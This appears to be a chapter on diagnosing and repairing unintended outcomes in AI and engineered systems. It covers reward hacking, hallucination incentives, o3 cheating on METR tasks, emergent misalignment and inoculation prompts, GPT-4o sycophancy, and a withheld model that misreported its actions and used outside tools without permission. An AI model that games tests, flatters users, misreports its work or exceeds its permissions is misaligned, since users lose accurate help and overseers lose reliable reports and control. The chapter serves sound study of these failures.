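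Finally, a model may lack the ability to do a task. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

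| Cause | Score the training reward would give the behaviour | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Mis-stated reward | High | Correct the reward, retrain and see whether the behaviour goes away |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Low, although the same habit scored well in training | Try cases where the intended goal and the suspected one conflict |
| Lack of ability | Low | Give the model more time, hints or worked examples |

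A mis-stated reward is a specification error in the sense used so far. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to classify. The agent in the coin game departs from its specification, as a badly built product does, but the engineers carried out the training as planned. The training levels could also be counted as part of the specification, which was then at fault because the coin was always at the far wall, so the agent could not learn from the levels which of the two mattered. Treating the levels as part of the specification is probably more useful to a designer, who can change them.

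### When a higher score means a worse result

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the reward the designers wrote but does badly at what they wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines it formally and examines when a proxy reward is safe from it.

Suppose a household robot's battery lasts long enough to clean one room. Its designers reward it for each gram of dust it collects, but the household wants the rooms people use to be clean.

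| Policy | Dust collected (proxy return) | Value to the household (true return) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 20 | 10 |
| Clean the bedroom | 35 | 6 |
| Clean the attic | 60 | 1 |

If training starts with the kitchen and moves towards higher scores, it will reach the bedroom and then the attic. As it does, the proxy return triples and the true return falls by 90%.

"Slip" is a poor word for this outcome, because people usually make fewer slips with practice, whereas this robot learned to go to the attic through practice and will keep going there. An engineer who recorded that the robot "went to the wrong room" and ordered more training on the same reward would strengthen the habit. The robot met the standard its designers gave it but not the household's, so the engineer should record that the reward was wrong.

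To define the problem in general, let *J*(π) be the true return that a policy π can expect, and let *J*′(π) be its expected proxy return. The true reward and the proxy are hackable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, such that

*J*′(π₁) < *J*′(π₂) and *J*(π₁) > *J*(π₂).

A proxy reward is unhackable if there is no pair of policies, π₁ and π₂, for which moving from π₁ to π₂ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward.

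Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies almost never exist if the agent may act at random. If all policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that every policy gets the same return. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that reward depends only on the current step. It covers any set of policies that contains an "open" subset, which roughly means that one can adjust all the probabilities in some policy slightly and stay within the set. The theorem therefore still applies when the agent is restricted to nearly optimal policies, or to nearly predictable ones. But if the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random, and at least two of them behave differently, then some proxy is unhackable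 without being trivial or repeating the true ranking.

One of the paper's examples shows why randomness matters. A robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it, the proxy is unhackable. If the robot can choose at random, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic with 90% probability, scores an average of 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

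Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is strict. A single badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come across it. They remark that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so a dishwashing reward that undervalues solving climate change does little harm. They also wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. But the theorem means that developers cannot rule out reward hacking just by writing a sensible-looking proxy. As with bugs, they can therefore foresee reward hacking in general, even if they cannot foresee the particular trick.

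### Why models answer when they do not know

Chatbots sometimes invent facts, which researchers call hallucinations or confabulations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if the model knew it, and got three different wrong dates. "Why Language Models Hallucinate", their paper, argues that training and testing both encourage these inventions, even though they seem to be plain errors.

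The first part of the argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to match the patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this can produce false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. They link writing statements to judging them. A model that assigns a probability to every statement can sort an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones by accepting those whose probability is above a certain level. If the facts follow no pattern, as with strangers' birthdays, nobody can reliably sort statements about facts missing from the training text. They show that the share of false statements a model writes is at least about twice the share it would sort wrongly.

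If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound holds when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often statements are true. Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated models. Invented birthdays are therefore a by-product of doing well at pretraining, and "departure from the design" describes them poorly.

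The second part of the argument is that later training could teach the model to admit ignorance but often doesn't, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is the better strategy even when *p* is 1%. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contained a made-up claim.

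Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each can answer 60 correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Abstaining model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 64 |
| 1 point | 60 | 28 |
| 3 points | 60 | −44 |
| 9 points | 60 | −260 |

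With no penalty, the model that made 36 false statements comes out ahead.

The remedy in the paper is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0.

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) If a test-setter starts instead with a penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer, the threshold is *k*/(1 + *k*). Even with a penalty of a quarter of a point, a guess with less than a 20% chance of being right lowers the expected score.

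By this account, a model that confidently makes up an answer can violate the ideal specification, which is to be truthful, while following the design specification, which is to score well on tests. One organisation may write the tests and another may train models to do well on them, so an investigator should find out which tests influenced the training.

### How much the grading explains

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what the grading rewards, not how much of a model's behaviour the grading caused. The 2025 paper does not compare otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules. Confident falsehoods also have other explanations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that benchmarks reward guessing, but adds that training on human ratings can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*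 (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not be a guess, because models also repeat common human misconceptions. If a model assigns a 95% probability to a popular myth, a 90% threshold will not stop it from repeating the myth, because the model is applying the scoring rule correctly to a bad estimate.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the research, answers the opposite objection, that hallucinations are inevitable and the grading hardly matters. It points out that a model can always abstain, though a model that abstained whenever it had any doubt would be of little use. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" is crude. It treats a small error like a dangerous one, and it does not suit a biography, which may contain thirty facts.

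Later tests suggest that stating the threshold is not enough. The team published a new version of its argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). In its case study, four leading models received the scoring rule along with the questions. They abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

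Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the same rule on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at the 75% threshold. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the threshold slightly lowered the rate. The models' behaviour therefore depended on the permission to abstain and hardly at all on the threshold. The threshold still had little effect when Moon gave the models the probability that a given answer was correct, so that they didn't have to estimate it.

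These results make it less likely that better instructions alone would get the models to behave well. They don't refute the claim about incentives, because Moon's main tests changed the instructions and not the training. When Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model to follow stated thresholds, it did not consistently apply thresholds it had not seen. An investigator looking at an invented answer therefore needs to check at least whether training rewarded guessing and whether the model can tell when it is guessing. Asking the question again under a different scoring rule helps only with a model already shown to respond to such rules.

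### Systematic and incoherent errors

Repeating a task many times can help designers distinguish learned behaviour from a slip, which they cannot do from one failure. If the model fails in the same way each time, it has probably learned to do the wrong thing. If it fails differently each time and sometimes succeeds, "slip" is a much better description.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

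error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose the right answer is 10 and each of three models answers twice.

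| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10, 16 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.5 |

The model that answered 13 both times and the model that answered 7 and 13 have the same total error but need different repairs. Averaging many answers would fix the second model, whose errors are scattered, but not the first, whose errors are consistent.

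The researchers applied versions of this formula to science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each task at least 30 times. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family.

Longer reasoning was associated with more incoherent errors on all of these tasks. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, Hägele and colleagues sampled repeated attempts at the same question and compared the longer half of the attempts with the shorter half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although about equally accurate. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every sample.

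Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

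Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes somewhat further than their evidence. They measure incoherence as variance's share of total error, so it can rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 9 to 4, total error drops from 18 to 5, but incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. The leading models in the study also date from the first half of 2025.

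The choice of tasks matters more, because the researchers used tasks with clear right answers and believed that the rewards behind them were not seriously mis-stated. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. If developers mis-state a reward, the researchers expect the second kind to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model follows its given objective more closely. The dust-collecting robot would then have almost no variance and would clean the attic every time. The study therefore gives no reason to expect reward hacking to become random as models improve.

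Developers are still responsible when a model's errors are incoherent. If they have measured the error rate and release the model, they have accepted that rate, as with the skin cancer model's expected errors.

### Harmful actions after harmless instructions

Computer-use agents are models that operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and files. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an ordinary user gives such an agent an innocent task. In one example, the user asks for a new account with restricted access through SSH, a system for logging in to a computer remotely. The agent switches on password logins for every account, which makes the whole machine easier to attack.

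The paper uses "unintended behaviour" more narrowly than most writers do. The behaviour must meet four conditions:

1. It departs from what the user intended.
2. It follows from harmless instructions in a harmless setting, with no attacker involved.
3. It is unsafe, and not merely irrelevant.
4. The agent works towards the harmful result, as far as its written reasoning shows.

The fourth condition excludes ordinary mistakes, such as an agent clicking "Delete" after correctly working out that it should click "Save". Jones and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of these mistakes.

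AutoElicit is a system for finding harmful cases. A language model takes a task from an existing benchmark, proposes a plausible harm and rewords the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. The agent attempts the task, and the system uses the result to reword the instruction again, while checking that it still looks realistic and innocent. The search started from 361 such rewordings. With Claude 4.5 Haiku as the agent, it produced harm from up to 72.5% of those involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. Many of the wordings that led to harm also did so with other companies' agents.

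AutoElicit searches for wordings that lead agents to cause harm and can try several, so a high percentage shows that many ordinary requests are close to a dangerous wording. These percentages do not estimate how often agents harm their users. They are still worrying for a developer, because a product with millions of users will receive requests worded in many different ways.

The distinction between unintended behaviours and mistakes is harder to defend. In the SSH example, the agent took deliberate steps because it had misread an ambiguous instruction. One could reasonably call that a mistake about what the user wanted, and a more capable model might avoid it. Jones and colleagues also concede that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The study excludes accidental errors by definition, so it is not evidence against the finding that many errors are incoherent.

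Nobody can list everything an agent must not do while creating an account. The developer knows this when it releases the product, so it shouldn't blame the user for an incomplete instruction. The paper argues that a trustworthy agent must stay safe when its instructions are imperfect. That seems right, and it makes filling the gaps safely part of the developer's specification.

### Shortcuts that a model can identify as unwanted

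Asking a model about a failure can suggest that it wasn't a misunderstanding, even if it looked like one. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that several leading models had cheated on its programming tasks. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but instead it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and returned that. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no.

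Other tests are consistent with this. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios and found that o3 hacked far more than the others, often after being told not to. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports cases where models restated the rules of a game in their reasoning, dismissed the legitimate options and then cheated. A model that had cheated once in a game almost always cheated again, which suggests that the first time was not an accident.

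*EvilGenie* (2025) reports that METR later found reward hacking in 18 of 789 attempts by GPT-5, or 2.3%. On tasks with unambiguous instructions, *EvilGenie* itself found a rate of 0.7% for GPT-5.

METR's finding makes it much less likely that o3 cheated because it could not work out what the user wanted. The finding is weaker evidence of why it did cheat. Answering a question about a finished program is a different task from writing one, and o3 may not have used the information behind its answer when it wrote the program. A pointed question may also prompt a particular answer. The most likely cause is that training rewarded o3 for programs that passed tests, including some that passed by cheating. Outsiders cannot confirm this without the training records.

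Clearer instructions help when a model has misread the request. If the model can already describe the request correctly, they may achieve little, and the designer should examine what training rewarded.

### When the label changes the behaviour

Designers' description of a language model's behaviour can affect the model, because the description may be part of the text it learns from, whereas calling a pump's leak an error has no effect on the pump.

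*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports that models learned to cheat on programming tasks when trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The models also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

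The team then added a statement to the training instructions that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but they did not develop the wider misalignment. This technique is now called inoculation prompting. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives the wording of several framings that researchers can compare. The most permissive is an instruction to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", because this will help to test the training tasks. The harshest is a warning that "only dangerously misaligned AIs" would use such hacks.

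One plausible explanation is that ordinary text associates cheating with bad character, so a model that learns to cheat when its instructions forbid it may also pick up a rule-breaker's other habits. If the instructions permit the shortcut, the model breaks no rule by taking it and learns a narrower behaviour.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that the model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to hack without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned, while those that learned to hack under one scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. The paper also cites a replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

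Jose and Stastny then tried delivering the same message before the reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, and kept doing so when challenged. Yet after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than reward hackers trained without the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 across all runs on the misalignment scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The same label had helped when it was in the instructions during training. A designer therefore cannot assume that a model's stated opinion of a behaviour predicts how learning that behaviour will affect it.

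The benefit may also be less complete than standard tests suggest. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad examples, such as insecure code and obvious lies, with prompts that presented the behaviour as acceptable. The models passed the usual tests but gave misaligned answers when a test prompt resembled the training prompt, in some cases even when the new prompt had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but did not disappear when the models learned from their own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies train them. Because these experiments trained models to imitate examples and did not use reinforcement learning, they give reason for caution about Anthropic's result but do not refute it.

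The same paper shows that a revealed specification can mislead if it comes from one set of tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format.

Designers can still call reward hacking an error, because the words that affected the model were in its training prompt. A label in an incident report has no such effect unless somebody later trains a model on it. A company can permit a shortcut in the training instructions to limit the damage, and still record it as a failure and refuse to release a model that takes it. The company should note both decisions and the exact wording of the prompt, since later testers will need that wording to look for misalignment that appears only when something resembles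 it.

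## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

Knowing the cause of an unintended outcome narrows the choice of repair. For example, more training on a faulty reward will not stop a model from exploiting that reward, and a better requirement will not fix a miscalibrated sensor. The table gives the usual repair for each finding and a result that would show the repair had failed.

| Finding | Repair | Sign that the repair failed |
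|---|---|---|
| The build departs from the specification | Correct the code, the part or the installation | The harm recurs in a copy that meets the specification |
| The requirement or the metric is wrong | Rewrite it, then rebuild or retrain | The new metric improves but the harm does not fall |
| Sound parts interact unsafely, or nobody can step in | Change the connections, the feedback or who can stop the system | The harm recurs when testers recreate the original conditions in the whole system |
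| The goal produces the harm | Change the goal or put a limit on it | Managers keep granting exemptions from the limit |
| The harm is serious and nobody has a tested repair | Restrict the product or withdraw it | People switch to a substitute that does the same harm |
| Every repair would cost more than the harm it prevents | Accept the effect and disclose it | The harm exceeds the estimate, or the people exposed never heard about it |

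A team can combine these repairs. MCAS, for example, needed repairs at several levels, while the hospital risk score's new label was a rewritten requirement.

A team can restrict or withdraw a product on the day it learns of a serious harm and look for the cause afterwards. Doing so can itself do harm if people depend on the product. A hospital that switches off its risk score still has to choose patients, and its old method may have been worse.

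### Single-loop and double-loop learning

In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) distinguished correcting errors against fixed goals (single-loop learning) from questioning the goals (double-loop learning). A thermostat set to 68°F does the equivalent of single-loop learning when it turns the heat on in a cold room. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether 68°F was the right setting.

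Designers who use the error framing stay within single-loop learning, correcting the outcome without reconsidering the goal. That is usually fine. Most rooms are cold for reasons unrelated to the target temperature, and a building manager who reconsidered the target every time would have little time for other work. The function framing makes designers more likely to question the goal, which is double-loop learning, but they can still describe a harm as part of what their system does and leave the goal unchanged.

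Argyris thought that most organisations suppress double-loop learning, often without realising it. One of his examples is a large newspaper whose senior managers competed to win arguments. They believed a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. A year after they introduced both, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were now hidden in the new financial system. The managers who had most opposed discussing their rivalry admitted that the system had made it harder to deal with.

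Argyris also expected trouble when a correction would embarrass a person or a department, even if it didn't require anyone to question a goal. A simple coding error can therefore be hard to repair if the repair would expose a manager who ignored warnings. Staff who expect unfair blame may withhold information or give their superiors doctored figures.

This is difficult partly because senior managers need figures they can compare across many sites, while people close to the work know details that are hard to quantify. If the figures measure progress towards the wrong goal, those details may be the only sign of it.

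Argyris wrote that his model of how organisations learn fitted every organisation he and his colleagues had studied. The article therefore has no contrasting case and cannot show what an organisation that is good at double-loop learning does differently. The newspaper story is also brief and includes no measurements, but it is still a useful warning about repairs that tighten control without changing what people are trying to do.

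### An order of preference for repairs

Engineers have a standard way of ranking repairs that address the same cause. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E, lists five kinds of measure in decreasing order of effectiveness. The table applies them to the rental cars that stopped working on Washington's ferries because their anti-theft devices reacted to movement while the engine was off.

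| Measure | Possible repair for the rental cars |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design or material | Fit a device that does not react to movement |
| Alter the design to make the harm rarer or less severe | Disable the car for ten minutes, so that it does not need a tow truck |
| Add an engineered feature or device that interrupts the sequence | Add a location sensor that suspends the device on ferry routes |
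| Provide a warning device | Sound an alarm before the car is disabled |
| Use signs, procedures, training or protective equipment | Put up a sign telling drivers to switch the device off before boarding |

The sign is the cheapest repair, but it works only if every driver reads and understands it and knows how to switch off the device. A car without the motion trigger is safe on a ferry whatever the driver does.

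The Department of Defense advises against relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone when a hazard could cause death, permanent disability, several hospital admissions or a loss of at least $1 million. It classifies a hazard's probability as "eliminated" only when the hazard is no longer present, which training and warnings cannot achieve. Boeing relied on pilots to counter MCAS, using the least preferred type of safeguard against a hazard that could kill everyone on board.

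The order has limits. Because it allows for cost, schedule and performance, a team can move down the list by arguing that a better measure isn't feasible. Eliminating a hazard also means finding another design for the same mission, so a team that doubts the mission has to raise that separately. A safer design can also create new problems. Without the motion trigger, for instance, the rental cars might be easier for thieves to tow away.

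If risk remains, the Department of Defense requires an authorised person to accept it before anyone is exposed to it. For the two highest levels of risk, a representative of the users must formally agree first. This is a good model for any organisation that decides to accept and disclose an effect, because it stops engineers from accepting a danger on other people's behalf without asking them.

### Patch or redesign?

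Teams often have to choose a repair before they know the cause. Suppose a patch costs 1 and works only if the build is at fault, while a redesign costs 5 and works whether the fault is in the build or the goal. If the team tries the patch and it fails, the continuing harm causes a loss of 20, and the team still has to pay for the redesign.

Let *p* be the probability that the goal is at fault. The expected cost of patching first is

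(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (1 + 20 + 5) = 1 + 25*p*.

Patching first costs 1 + 25*p* on average and redesigning at once costs 5, so redesigning is better when *p* > 0.16. The team should therefore redesign even if it is 80% sure that the build is at fault, because *p* is then 0.2 and patching first costs 6 on average.

More generally, if the patch costs *C*, the redesign costs *R* and a failed patch causes a loss of *L*, patching first is better when

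*p* < (*R* − *C*) / (*L* + *R*).

| Situation | *C* | *R* | *L* | Redesign is better when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1 | 5 | 20 | 0.16 |
| A failed patch does little damage | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| A failed patch is a disaster | 1 | 5 | 100 | 0.04 |
| The redesign is very expensive | 1 | 50 | 20 | 0.70 |
| The patch costs almost as much as the redesign | 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.04 |

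Patching first is the better choice when a failed patch would cause little loss or a redesign would take a lot of resources. A team can reduce the loss by releasing the patch to a few users, watching for the original harm and keeping the old version ready. If this cuts the loss from 20 to 2, patching first makes sense even when the goal is slightly more likely than not to be the source of the problem.

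The answer also depends on whose losses the team counts. Suppose the company would bear only 5 of the 20 and its customers would bear the rest. Counting only its own losses, the company should patch first unless *p* exceeds 0.40. When *p* is between 0.16 and 0.40, patching first saves the company money but raises the total cost to the company and its customers.

Testing for the cause first can be better than going straight to either repair. With a perfect test, the team patches if the build is at fault and redesigns if it is not, for an expected cost of 1 + 4*p* plus the price of the test. At *p* = 0.16, the expected repair cost is 1.64, compared with 5 without the test, so the team should be willing to pay up to 3.36 for the test, more than three times the cost of the patch.

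The example favors redesign by assuming that it always works. If the redesign had a 10% chance of causing a new loss of 20, its expected cost would rise to 7, patching first would cost 1 + 27*p*, and the threshold would be about 0.22. In practice nobody knows *p* precisely, but the team only has to judge whether it is above or below the threshold. Two engineers who estimate *p* at 0.3 and 0.6 disagree substantially about the cause, but in the original example both should choose the redesign.

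### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to choose a repair quickly after an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophantic" for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied by celebrating hunger.

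Within days, OpenAI published a short account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it published a much fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI updates a model by training it on examples of ideal responses and then using reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score the model's responses on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

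The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

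| Weight of users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply now scores higher, even though neither signal has changed. With these numbers, it scores higher whenever the weight of users' ratings is above about 43%.

OpenAI tested the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Test | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
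|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off | They were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | The update went on to user trials | The tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users |
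| A/B tests, which compare versions on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | The measures were not detailed enough to reveal sycophancy |

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The outcome was therefore at least foreseeable, and some staff had foreseen the general risk.

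OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good figures. It released the update because users had liked it, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The testers had the kind of detailed knowledge that Argyris thought figures leave out.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

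The new system prompt was a good emergency measure, but it was more like a procedure than a design change because the trained tendency was still in the model. Restoring the old version removed whatever the update had added.

For the longer term, OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let some volunteers try certain models early, announce even small updates and offer users a choice of default personalities.

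### Three readings of the episode

The episode looks most like an error when treated as a faulty update. The developer Simon Willison took this view in a blog post, *2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025), comparing OpenAI's longer account to a good report on a service outage and calling the incident a "personality bug". The evidence supports this reading, since the behaviour became much worse after one update and violated OpenAI's stated rules, and OpenAI could undo the update in a day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* also blames lapses in quality control.

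*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while, and that the update made this existing pattern much worse. If so, the rollback returned users to a milder form of the same behaviour, whereas this reading implies that it should have solved the problem.

A faulty reward would explain why the engineers didn't catch the problem. The model could have become sycophantic without any coding mistake, by learning the behaviour that the combined rewards favoured. OpenAI says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. However, the evidence doesn't isolate the new reward as the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its accounts do not describe retraining the model without that reward. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

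A critic could go further and attribute flattery to engagement incentives, since a company gains when people enjoy its chatbot and come back. OpenAI's A/B tests look at usage patterns as well as ratings, and OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts because the results were good. Users' approval therefore affected both the training and the decision to release.

This evidence shows that OpenAI gave users' approval too much weight, but not that it wanted a flattering chatbot. The company withdrew the update within days and published an account critical of its own decisions. Neither step proves good motives, since users were complaining and the publicity was bad. A better test would be whether OpenAI keeps a less flattering model when that model lowers usage, but its two accounts contain no such case.

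A faulty reward is the best-supported explanation for the model's behaviour, and the weight given to users' approval is the best explanation for its release. Each explanation implies a different repair.

| Reading | Repair | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | Restore the previous version | Sycophancy that was already there |
| Faulty reward | Change the mixture of rewards and test for sycophancy | A release decision that again favours what users like |
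| Engagement incentives | Stop good user figures from overriding other evidence | A technical cause, such as the effect of memory |

OpenAI carried out or promised all three. Its commitment to block releases even when users like them comes closest to double-loop learning, because it changes a rule for making decisions. Some of its other plans could recreate the problem. A person who depends on a flattering chatbot may report satisfaction for months, so long-term satisfaction is also an imperfect proxy for what is good for users. A choice of personalities could let people who enjoy flattery pick the one that flatters most.

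### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October, because of its behaviour. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model could complete more difficult tasks without help than earlier models could. But it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

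OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. It had earlier called the model state-of-the-art in areas such as software engineering and science (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a conflict between persistence and unauthorised behaviour (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*). A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle can finish longer tasks, but it may also go around one that somebody put there on purpose.

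If that explains the problem, a small patch would probably not have been enough, because the behaviour OpenAI feared came partly from the same source as the ability it wanted. The company would have had to specify more carefully when a model should stop and ask. OpenAI might also have found a narrower training fault that it did not disclose.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was a sensible choice under uncertainty. It protected customers from the harm a failed patch would have caused, and they had an alternative in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The choice would have been harder if GPT-6 Astra had been much worse or had the same faults.

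Withholding a model from customers does not protect the company's own systems if staff keep using it. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. Jain said that development had to be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. This evaluation and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are good evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its release, as OpenAI promised in 2025, but they do not show how well the company now tests for sycophancy.

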